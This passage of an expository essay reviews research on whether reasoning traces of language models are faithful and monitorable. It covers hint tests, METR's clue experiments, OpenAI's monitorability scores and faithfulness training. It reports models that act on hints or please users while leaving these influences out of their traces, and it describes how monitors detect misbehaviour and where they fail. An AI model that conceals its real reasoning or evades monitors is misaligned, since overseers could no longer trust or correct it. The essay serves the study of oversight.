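The simplest test was to replace the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace had mattered. The answer changed for more than 20% of the silent traces in many settings, and for 60% in one. Another method alters the model's weights to make it unlearn one step of the trace, then checks whether the model's answer without a trace changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that could be tested this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

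Both measures test whether the answer is connected to the content of the trace, so they bear more on premise 2 than on premise 4. The unlearning result is also weak evidence about the written steps, because the method applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without a trace. So in every case tested, the model had reached the hinted answer without writing anything. The result suggests that the answer and the step draw on the same knowledge in the weights, but not that writing the step helped the model reach the answer.

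Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model that omits the hint once would mention it if it wrote more traces. They sampled 128 responses per question and kept the $n$ responses that switched to the hinted answer. If $c$ of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen responses does is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over questions. With 16 responses and a professor's opinion as the hint, Gemma-3-4b reached nearly 90%, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata, or consisted of black squares marking an option, more samples hardly helped any of the three models.

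Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor hint as a sign that the traces were incomplete because space was limited. But any model that sometimes mentions the hint will score well if it has enough attempts. If each response has an independent 10% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%, though a doctor normally reads only one trace. They reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, from different starting points. However, where the chance of a mention is close to zero, the curve would be nearly flat, as it was for metadata and black squares.

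Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. It depends on the question, which may be plain ($x$) or contain the hint ($x_h$), and on the trace, which the model wrote for the plain question ($c$) or for the hinted one ($c_h$). The two effects are

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\right], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\right]$$

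In a hypothetical example, a model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when the prompt has no hint and the trace is the one it wrote for that prompt. Adding the hint while keeping the same trace raises the probability to 0.35, so the direct effect is 0.25. Leaving the hint out but using the trace the model wrote when it saw the hint raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.60, so the indirect effect is 0.50. The hint can affect the answer only through the trace in this second case, because it is not in the prompt.

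Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect of the professor hint in all three small models, even though the traces never mentioned the professor. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for the metadata hint, and generally smaller for the black squares hint. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the traces written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

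A rationalisation can also have an indirect effect. In Anthropic's example, a long argument that fish causes cancer could well make the model more likely to answer "fish". The argument would then be one cause of the answer, but a reader would still not know why the model produced that argument.

Zaman and Srivastava's judge was also unreliable. Measured against their own labels, it had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so it missed most of the traces that mentioned a hint. Their results for the dots and for unlearning held when they kept only traces that contained none of the hint's words.

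In a one-sentence reply to the objection, Barez and colleagues grant that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of it a dangerous risk. The reply doesn't address the mediation results. Elsewhere, they distinguish a "causal" trace, whose steps measurably affect the answer, from a faithful one, and they regard the causal kind as useful but incomplete. Silent traces with an indirect effect seem to fit that description. The two papers agree more about the experiments than their titles suggest.

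### How much a trace should contain

No test measures faithfulness directly, so experimenters often check only whether the answer depends on anything besides the text of the trace. A trace could fail this test and still be accurate. For example, a network might work out 13 and then 30 in a single pass, and afterwards write out the same calculation in six steps. The trace would describe the calculation correctly, even though the network had reached the answer before writing any of it.

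On this view, omissions are also unsurprising, because any explanation short enough to read leaves out most causes. Researchers who study a network's internals face a similar difficulty, because when they disable one component, another may take over. This "Hydra Effect", which Barez and colleagues mention, complicates those methods, but researchers still use them.

This is a good reason not to dismiss traces altogether, and it weakens conclusions drawn from edited traces. It is less convincing against the hint test, where the experimenters have identified a cause that changed the answer and the model could have reported it in a few words. Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because the traces that didn't mention the hint in Chen and colleagues' study were longer than those that did.

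### Hints that take some working out

METR asked whether traces would be more informative if the model had to reason to use the hint. It first replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult math problems that have whole-number answers, and used only problems the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then gave the right answer with a hint in the prompt, it had almost certainly used the hint.

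METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer, while others hid it in a calculation, such as the length of a phrase plus 4,002. To measure how much a model needed its trace, METR asked it to solve each clue without writing anything first. The clues copied from Anthropic's experiments were trivial for every model tested, which supports Anthropic's caveat about its questions.

METR judged the traces by two standards. A strictly faithful trace has to acknowledge the clue, while a trace that is faithful in the relaxed sense only has to show every major step of the reasoning. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. The trace is faithful by the relaxed standard because it shows the calculation, but not by the strict one, because it gives a false source for the calculation.

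The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even on complex clues, but by the relaxed standard they almost never failed when they needed the trace to solve the clue. METR examined 21,272 such runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, and found three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the reasoning nor mentioned the clue.

METR then gave the traces, without the clues, to OpenAI's o3 and asked it to detect whether the model that wrote each trace had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of the runs without one. It also detected about 99% of the runs in which the clue was trivial, although many of those traces were unfaithful. Detection still worked when prompts were designed to make the models hide their reasoning.

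The detector had an easier task than it would in practice. The runs with a clue used problems the model couldn't solve, and the runs without one used problems it could. The detector may therefore have flagged traces just because they reached the right answer without a real solution. The models had also ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used what it calls a "rather unnatural prompt" to push them to use the clues. METR acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues unusually often.

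False alarms would also be a problem when the behaviour is rare. If a model used a forbidden clue in 10 of 10,000 runs, a detector with the same accuracy would probably catch all 10 but would also flag about 380 runs in which the model hadn't used the clue.

METR's results and Chen and colleagues' are compatible because they concern different kinds of cause. When a model has to work out a clue, its working appears in the trace, but a cue it can use in a single pass may leave nothing there. METR expects complex misbehaviour, such as planning sabotage, to be easy to detect, but warns that simple influences may not be, such as wanting to please the user or considering a protected characteristic when reviewing a job application. The doctor's question also involves a simple influence. If a note in the patient's file mentions a suspected diagnosis, the model can adopt it without any calculation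 and then write a sound argument from the scan.

### The comparison with people

People also leave causes out of their explanations. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. This resembles a hint test with an admission rate of zero. If we accept such explanations from people, it may seem unfair to demand more from models.

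Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding traces to a higher standard than people's accounts. The first is that in critical fields these accounts can be checked against other evidence, such as official documents and licences, while users often accept traces unchecked. This criticism of how people use traces supports checking them, but it doesn't show that the traces themselves have to meet a higher standard. Models are also easier to check than people in one respect. A hospital can run a model repeatedly with and without one line of a patient's file, but it can't ask a doctor to diagnose the same patient again with that line missing and no memory of the first attempt.

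Another reason is that training can teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to hide its objectives. People aren't normally trained to separate what they say from what they think, although many occupations teach them to present their reasons selectively. Reinforcement learning can apply the same pressure over a great many attempts, and the experiment with rewarded hints shows that a model can learn to exploit a cue almost every time while hardly ever mentioning it. This is the strongest of the three reasons, but its strength depends on how developers trained the particular model, which a reader of the trace usually doesn't know.

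Finally, Barez and colleagues argue that it is feasible to bring traces into line with the computation because inspecting a model's activations is legally and morally acceptable, while inspecting a person's thoughts is not. But being allowed to inspect activations doesn't make them possible to understand, and they also say that the most detailed methods scale poorly. Their argument does support examining the activations directly with whatever methods exist, even when the trace looks complete.

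## What training a model to reason does to its trace

Reasoning training can change how often traces mention what influenced the answer, how readable they are and how well they predict behaviour, and these can change independently. In hint tests, models with reasoning training mention the hint more often than models without it, but still frequently omit it. Training that rewards only correct answers does not reward readability, and some traces have become harder to read. Two large training runs at OpenAI made little difference to how well monitors predicted behaviour. A newer OpenAI model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, mostly because it writes less, and reasoning training may not be the cause.

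### How often traces admit an influence

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared three reasoning models with similar models that had no reasoning training. They told every model to think step by step, so both kinds wrote traces. One of their cues was a line in the prompt giving a Stanford professor's opinion. When this cue made a model switch its answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which had no reasoning training, did so only 7% of the time. Another language model judged the traces and counted only those that described the opinion as having changed the answer, not those that just repeated it.

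The table gives the percentage of switched answers whose traces met this standard, for five of the seven kinds of cue.

| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square that marks the right answer in the worked examples and one option in the question | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
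| A long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| An answer planted as the model's own earlier reply | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A follow-up from the user: "Are you sure?" | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

The reasoning models did better on the first three cues, but on the last two they did no better than if they had mentioned cues at random. Their traces were often two to five times as long, so they might have acknowledged more cues simply by covering more of the prompt. Chua and Evans therefore also counted cases where a trace cited a cue as an influence but the cue hadn't changed the answer. The reasoning models still scored much higher on a measure that penalises these false claims.

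The comparison between R1 and V3 can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek built both on the same base model, but all of their later training may have differed. The two rates also cover different questions, because each counts only those on which that model switched its answer. Another result suggests that a model doesn't need reinforcement learning of its own to describe what influenced its answer. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to imitate R1's traces described the professor's influence 48% of the time, while the ordinary Llama almost never did. The fine-tuned model described the black square's influence only 9% of the time, though, compared with 25% for R1.

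Chua and Evans suggest that training may make ordinary chat models less likely to acknowledge a cue that changed their answer. Developers often train these models with a reward model that scores the whole response, including the steps. The reward model has no information about whether a cue changed the answer, so it may score "I'll go with the professor" as poor reasoning. A reward based only on the final answer is the same whether or not the steps acknowledge the cue. To test this, Chua and Evans collected pairs of responses that gave the same answer, one acknowledging the cue and one not, and had GPT-4o rate how well each followed instructions. Leaving out ties, GPT-4o rated the response without the acknowledgement higher in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on which model had written them. Always choosing the shorter response would select the one without the acknowledgement even more often,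 in 69% to 82% of pairs.

This evidence is indirect, since GPT-4o stood in for the reward models that developers use. But it fits a broader concern that rewarding traces for looking benign can make them less informative.

Following one model through training shows the effect of reinforcement learning more clearly than comparing different models. Chen and colleagues followed an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that its admission rate rose at first, then levelled off below 30%. Reinforcement learning on hard problems seems to make admissions more common, but not common enough for a reader to conclude much from their absence.

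### Whether the trace stays readable

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the language reward that DeepSeek-AI added for R1 slightly reduced performance.

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI had already found a similar trade-off in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). When they trained a model on grade-school math problems and rewarded only correct answers, people found its solutions harder to check. They then rewarded correct solutions that a smaller model could recognise as correct. People with limited time became better at judging these solutions, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained for correctness alone.

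Neither result establishes how much performance a current model loses by keeping its trace readable. The five reasoning models that Emmons and colleagues graded had almost perfectly legible traces and could still answer hard questions, so strong performance doesn't require an unreadable trace. Their developers may have given up some accuracy to keep the traces legible, but the grades don't measure how much.

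Traces may have since become harder to read. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader can generally follow the raw trace, but it contains more phrases whose meaning is unclear. AISI expects that some of these, such as the names of OpenAI's internal classification levels, would make sense to someone who knew the context. AISI tested single exchanges, and has preliminary evidence that the traces may become less legible later in a task with many turns.

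OpenAI gives outside readers only summaries of the traces, so improving the traces themselves would not help them. During AISI's tests, up to 80% of the summaries were missing for long simulated cyberattacks.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect reasoning training to produce informative traces. Developers don't penalise what the model writes in its trace, and the training favours traces that help it reach a rewarded answer. The second reason supports the premise that the answer depends on the text, but a trace in private code would be just as useful to the model. OpenAI therefore had to test whether a monitor could learn anything from the traces. The study, by Guan and colleagues, uses 13 evaluations with a total of 24 environments, of three kinds:

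- Intervention tests change something in the prompt or environment, for instance by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer.
- Process tests use tasks with only a few valid solutions. Experts list the possible routes, such as the theorems that would solve a math problem, and the monitor has to identify which one the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use a property that graders can check reliably, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict this property from what it sees of the model's work.

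The score is called g-mean². It multiplies the true positive rate (TPR), the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, by the true negative rate (TNR), the share of cases without the property that it clears:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

Suppose a monitor flags 80 of 100 runs in which the model cheated and clears 90 of 100 in which it didn't. Its score is the product of the two rates, $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. A monitor that flags every run or no runs scores 0, and one that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because if the model cheats in 5% of runs, a monitor that never flags anything is right 95% of the time.

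A detector can have a high g-mean² and still raise many false alarms. METR's detector of hidden clues would score about 0.96, but if the behaviour were as rare as in the earlier example, nearly all its alarms would be false.

### The effects of length, reinforcement learning and size

In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned longer were also generally easier to monitor.

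This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that traces omitting a hint were longer on average than traces mentioning it. But Chen and colleagues compared traces that a model wrote at one setting, where the longer ones may have come from harder questions, whereas OpenAI changed how much reasoning the models did. Even so, more reasoning doesn't always help the monitor. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU questions with added cues, and the monitor's score hardly changed. A model can follow such a cue without working anything out, so a longer trace may only contain more argument for the same answer.

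OpenAI tracked monitorability over two of its large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, much as the admission rate did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI concludes that reinforcement learning at current scales "does not materially degrade" monitorability, but acknowledges that it studied only two runs and that much larger ones might have a different effect. Limiting the length of traces, for example, encourages a model to write down less of its reasoning.

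The effect of model size is harder to isolate, because larger models are also more capable. OpenAI pretrained a family of models with compute that varied a hundredfold, then trained each one with reinforcement learning on the same math, science and coding tasks. It compared them at equal capability, measured by their average pass rate on three standard benchmarks. A small model with high reasoning effort could match a large model with low effort, and it was easier to monitor. One would expect this if the larger model did more of its reasoning within each forward pass and the smaller one did more in the text.

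A developer could therefore choose a smaller model that reasons for longer, though this would take more computing and perhaps slightly lower capability. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax". The estimate is rough, since OpenAI trained each model only once and one of them didn't fit the trend.

Monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether monitors can detect that a model is adapting its answer to please the user. METR expected traces to omit simple influences of this kind.

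OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. The monitor did better when it could read the trace the model wrote before replying to them, especially if the original reasoning effort had been low. It gained less from the reply alone. These preliminary results suggest that an investigator can sometimes get missing information from a model by questioning it afterward.

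### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used the same suite with a few added environments, and Sol was the monitor for both models. At most trace lengths, the monitor did worse on Astra, whether it saw only the trace or everything the model had produced. It did better on Astra when it saw only actions and final outputs, although OpenAI attributes part of that advantage to quirks of individual tests.

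Most of the gap comes from Astra's shorter traces, more of which are empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, the gap narrowed as the traces got longer and largely closed in several environments. That comparison helps explain the decline, but users choose a reasoning effort, not a trace length. At medium effort, Astra wrote much shorter traces than Sol and scored lower in almost all the environments.

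In two environments, the monitor did worse on Astra even with long traces. One involves health questions, with an intervention concerning a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave seemingly independent reasons for them. The final answers were more informative here, because Astra's mentioned the intervention more often than Sol's did. Young found the opposite pattern in open-weight models, whose traces mentioned hints far more often than their answers did.

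OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra having less tendency, and less need, to put its reasoning into words. AISI's results support the claim that it has less need. AISI estimated the difficulty of competition math problems that each model could solve without a trace at a 50% success rate, expressing difficulty as a length of time. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, although some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. If a model can do this much reasoning without a trace, fewer tasks require it to write its reasoning out.

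The architecture may also have changed. Fortune (2026) described reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass the input through the same layers several times before producing a token. Looping would allow more consecutive steps of computation per token. The safety experts in Fortune's report were mainly worried about the precedent, and didn't claim that looping had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorable traces. Since Astra and Sol may differ in architecture, size and training, the decline between them doesn't contradict OpenAI's earlier finding about reinforcement learning.

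A less informative trace also makes other safety results harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well have behaved better, since it also did better on a separate set of alignment tests. But if the monitor relied partly on traces, it may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. OpenAI has said it won't let monitoring weaken further past some limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

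### Rewarding traces that predict the model's answers

Developers could also train for faithful traces directly. Hase and Potts do this by rewarding traces that let a reader predict what the model would answer if the question were different. With added cues, their method, counterfactual simulation training, works as follows:

1. Take a question with a cue, such as the user's opinion, and make a copy without the cue.
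2. Run the model on both versions and record its answers.
3. Give a second model, the simulator, the question with the cue, along with the trace and answer. The simulator predicts the model's answer to the version without the cue. If the prediction is right, the trace counts as faithful.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the original model rewrite its own trace to state the cue's influence. Repeat up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
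5. Train the model to make faithful traces more likely and unfaithful ones less likely, then repeat from step 2.

For a question $x$ with a faithful trace and answer $(r^+, y^+)$ and an unfaithful pair $(r^-, y^-)$, the training minimises

$$-R \log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - 0.4\, R \log\left(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\right)$$

The first term falls as the faithful trace becomes more likely, and the second falls as the unfaithful one becomes less likely. The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. The weight $R$ depends on a comparison with another simulator that is given the answer but not the trace, which shows whether the trace improved the prediction or made it worse.

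In one example, a woman had eaten a doughnut that her husband was saving, and the model was asked whether this was morally unacceptable. The user suggested the answer was no. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B noted the user's view, then argued that the act was minor and answered no. After training, it argued that the act was unacceptable, wrote that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view, and again answered no. The method leaves the model as likely to defer to the user as before, but the trace now lets a reader predict that it would have answered yes without the suggestion.

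Hase and Potts report G-mean, the square root of OpenAI's g-mean², so their scores look higher. A G-mean of 70%, for example, corresponds to a g-mean² of 0.49. On four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law, the training raised GPT-OSS-120B's G-mean by 31 to 48 points. On the logic questions, the monitor detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The low false-alarm rate shows that the model did not improve its score by citing the cue every time. A monitor given only the answers did about as well as before, so the improvement came from the traces.

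Prompting models for better traces worked less well than training them. On MMLU, Qwen3-235B scored 25 points lower with the best prompts than after training, although a prompt that described the test did help. Reinforcement learning without the rewriting step took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean that rewriting reached in two. It also lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it at 133. The trained models' accuracy usually fell by only one or two points, and Hase and Potts think developers could avoid this by also rewarding correct answers.

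### Whether the gains carry over to other tests

Training a model on a hint test makes the test weaker evidence about traces in general, because the model may have learned only to report that kind of hint. Hase and Potts therefore tested the trained models on other material. The gains carried over to kinds of cue not used in training and to other sets of questions, including medical ones, where a smaller model trained on MMLU improved by 28 to 47 points across three sets.

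The gains were much smaller for cues that argued against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. The model had therefore not learned to report every cue that changed its answer. Hase and Potts link the smaller gains to earlier evidence that language models handle negation poorly.

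They also trained models on a more general test, in which a language model wrote a related second question, such as which item is least likely instead of most likely. They kept only questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the right answer, so the simulator had to get information from the trace. Simulator accuracy improved by about two points. On two of the four sets of questions, even this gain came about because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because the traces improved. Training on cues didn't help on these general questions, and training on the general questions didn't help with cues. A doctor could be more confident that training on cues would reveal the influence of a suggested diagnosis than that it would make the rest of the argument a reliable guide to the model's answers about similar patients.

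Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a broader objective. They argue that training judges each response separately, while many failures appear only when one compares responses to related inputs. They define a function $\phi$ that is 0 when two responses are consistent and −1 when they aren't, and add its average to the ordinary training objective $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\max_\theta \left[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\right]\right]$$

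The number $\lambda$ sets the weight given to consistency. For reasoning traces, the proposal is to change a factor in the prompt that the trace presents as decisive, then check whether the answer changes as the trace implies. For instance, if a trace bases a diagnosis on a shadow in the scan, removing the shadow should change the diagnosis.

This detects false claims better than omissions. If a note in the file also influenced the diagnosis and the trace doesn't mention it, changing only the shadow won't reveal the note's influence. Someone would still have to think of varying the note, as in a hint test.

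If a professor's opinion changed a model's answer but the trace contains a claim that the model ignored the opinion, consistency training could correct the claim or make the model actually ignore it. Pres and colleagues welcome either change. They warn that a model could also satisfy the objective with vague, cautious responses that never contradict one another, so they recommend combining the objective with rewards for helpfulness. They also cite another paper in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

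They hope that training on many kinds of consistency would generalise, much as training on some instructions helps models follow others. They offer no experiment on reasoning traces to support this, and Hase and Potts found no transfer between their two kinds of training, which is a reason for caution. But Hase and Potts trained on each kind separately, so their result doesn't refute the proposal.

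There is some evidence of wider gains from an objective that needs no cues at all. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, train models to increase the mutual information between the trace $C$ and the output $Y$. For a given prompt, this is the amount by which knowing the trace reduces uncertainty about the output:

$$I(C; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

In three models with degraded traces, the training restored most or all of the lost monitorability. In models whose traces were not degraded, it helped trace monitors predict unsafe behaviour and made consequential reasoning more common. It also helped probes, which make predictions from the network's activations.

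A trace can have high mutual information even if people can't understand it, as could be true of the private-code model's trace. A trace could also have high mutual information because its last line states the answer, even if the earlier steps played no part in producing it. The improved predictions of unsafe behaviour are therefore more persuasive than a rise in mutual information would be, because a monitor has to extract useful information from the text to make them.

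## Moving the reasoning into code, solvers and separate calls

Training can make a reasoning trace more informative, but the model can still write an answer that doesn't depend on it. Some researchers therefore have the model write only the steps. An external tool, such as a Python interpreter, then computes the answer from those steps without access to the original question. This design ensures that the answer depends on the written steps, so nobody needs to edit or cut the text to test whether it does.

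### A program that computes the answer

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built a system of this kind. One of their examples is a car park with 3 cars, where 2 more arrive and the question is how many there are now. In the translation stage, a language model splits the question into subquestions, notes which of them depend on others and which words of the question support them, and writes code to answer each one. Slightly simplified, the result looks like this:

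```python
# 1. How many cars are there at first? (independent)
cars_at_first = 3
# 2. How many cars arrive? (independent)
cars_arriving = 2
# 3. How many cars are there now? (depends on 1 and 2)
answer = cars_at_first + cars_arriving
```

In the problem-solving stage, a Python interpreter runs the code and returns 5.

The guarantee covers the program's execution. The interpreter skips the lines that begin with `#` and follows fixed rules for the rest, so anyone who knows Python can explain exactly why it returned 5. The argument for reading a trace as an explanation has four premises, and all of them hold for the step from program to answer. The program is readable, the interpreter has no other input, `+` means addition, and no unmentioned factor can change the result.

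The guarantee doesn't cover the translation, which Lyu and colleagues call "still opaque". The code doesn't show why the model wrote a 2 or chose to add. Suppose the triangle problem comes with an answer key of 30. A model that copies the key might write `answer = 30`, which a reader would notice, but it might also write `answer = 5 + 12 + 13` after choosing the 13 to make the total 30, and the interpreter would return the same number. The comments are no more reliable than an ordinary trace, because in the main experiments nothing forced them to agree with the code.

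Lyu and colleagues tested the method on ten benchmarks with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. They used Python for arithmetic problems and different solvers for other tasks, such as a planning program for a kitchen robot. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Ordinary chain of thought | Translation and solver |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 63.3 | 72.3 |
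| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 42.1 | 47.2 |
| SayCan (plans for a kitchen robot) | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| Date Understanding | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| CLUTRR (family relationships in a story) | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| StrategyQA (questions that combine several facts) | 72.5 | 63.0 |

When Codex wrote a program but had to state the answer itself instead of having the program run, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 points, to about what it scored with no steps. So Codex can't usually have found the answer first and then written a program to fit it. We can't assume the same of current models, which can solve much harder problems without writing out any steps.

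The method did worse on StrategyQA, which suits it badly. A typical question is whether a pear would sink in water. The difficulty is mostly in recalling facts, and a solver can't help with that. Codex also had to write these programs in Datalog, a logic language that was probably rare in its training data. Syntax errors accounted for 29% of the cases in which only the ordinary trace led to the right answer.

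A solver also accepts false facts. When asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the model correctly answered yes, but its steps included the claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India. Among chains with correct answers, human raters judged 66.7% fully correct on StrategyQA and over 90% on the word problems. A chain with a false fact still shows how the solver reached its answer, and a reader can find the error in it.

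Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had developed a similar method, PAL, to improve accuracy. Using Codex, PAL solved 72.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 65.6% for chain of thought. When one number in each question was replaced with a random integer of up to seven digits, PAL solved 61.2% and chain of thought 23.1%. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the chain-of-thought traces had nearly the same wording for small and large numbers, so most of the failures on large numbers were probably arithmetic errors.

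An interpreter can't repair a wrong formula, though. In the paper's opening example, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and a shop returns 6. The model's ordinary trace ends with 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The subtraction is correct, but the 6 should have been added, which gives 74. Python would also have returned 62 from that formula. Gao and colleagues found that descriptive variable names were critical to their method. Names don't affect how an interpreter runs a program, so they must help the model write the right one.

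*Logic-LM* (2023) extends the approach to logic puzzles and claims faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition conflates faithfulness with correctness. If the model formulates the puzzle wrongly, the solver solves a different puzzle, but its steps still explain the answer it gives.

### Separating the choice of facts from the inference

Researchers can also split the work among several calls to language models and limit what each call sees. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) alternates between choosing relevant facts and drawing a conclusion from them. This more than doubled a 7-billion-parameter model's performance on a set of ten logical tasks.

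Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, then trained a separate model for each job. In one example, the system has to choose the best way to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport, given some statements about runways, pathways and traffic. It works in rounds:

1. The selection model reads the question and the statements, and outputs only the labels of the statements it chooses. Software replaces the labels with the original text, so the model can't invent a fact.
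2. The inference model reads the selected statements, but not the question, and writes what follows from them. Its conclusion joins the list of available statements.
3. A third model, the halter, decides whether the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question. If it is, the halter picks the option that best matches that conclusion, this time without seeing the question.

The design guarantees that each statement used comes from the supplied list or an earlier conclusion. The conclusions may still not follow from those statements, because a language model draws them. The design also doesn't show why the selection model picks particular statements. That model sees the question, so it could be biased towards one answer from the start and pick statements that lead to it.

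Creswell and Shanahan tested whether the answers depended on the facts by replacing those facts with ones from an unrelated problem. Their system's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 72.4% to 9.4%. The accuracy of a model trained to write a proof and an answer in one go fell from 64.6% to 30.0%, so nearly half of its correct answers may have come from guessing or from knowledge in its weights.

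The separation had little effect on accuracy. With a search procedure that kept the most promising partial traces, the system answered 83.2% of these questions correctly, and 72.9% when the list also contained irrelevant statements. A model that wrote whole proofs itself, with the same kind of halter and search, scored 82.9% and 76.2%, but it made up facts on 18% and 40% of the problems, compared with 1% and 0% for the separated system. Both systems needed someone to supply the relevant statements in advance, which Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge is unlikely in most real settings.

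### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used separate calls without requiring a list of facts. To answer whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, their model first writes two subquestions, one about when each band formed. It answers each in a fresh call that includes only that subquestion, giving 1996 and 2004. The model can then write further subquestions that use these answers. In a final call, it is given the original question with all the subquestions and answers, and it chooses yes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues call this factored decomposition. They compared it with having the model write and answer its subquestions in a single context.

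The experiments used 300 questions from each of four benchmarks and an Anthropic model with the same base as Claude 1.3. The faithfulness tests adapt those of Lanham and colleagues and of Turpin and colleagues.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
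| Answers changed by an added mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |

Writing subquestions made the answer depend more on the text, but without separate contexts it also made the model more likely to follow the user's wrong suggestion. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts reduced the suggestion's effect, because those contexts usually did not include it. The calls that wrote the subquestions and chose the final answer did include it, which may explain the remaining loss of 9.2 points.

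Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw the model mention the suggestion under any of the methods. Separate contexts therefore make the reasoning more complete by keeping an influence out, and the model still doesn't report any influence that gets through. This could be enough for the doctor who wants to know whether a diagnosis came from the scan or from a note in the patient's file, because a call that receives only the scan and a neutral subquestion can't use the note. The doctor still wouldn't know what in the scan the call relied on, just as the answer "1996" doesn't show how the model recalled the date.

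Accuracy was 4.2 points lower than with chain of thought. Some subquestions made no sense without the original context, and the model sometimes repeated them without fixing the problem. The more recent *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) finds that decomposition can't supply facts a model lacks, though it does help models abstain when they lack those facts. Most of the 120 decompositions audited from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model were usable, but according to the paper, weaker models are less dependable at writing them.

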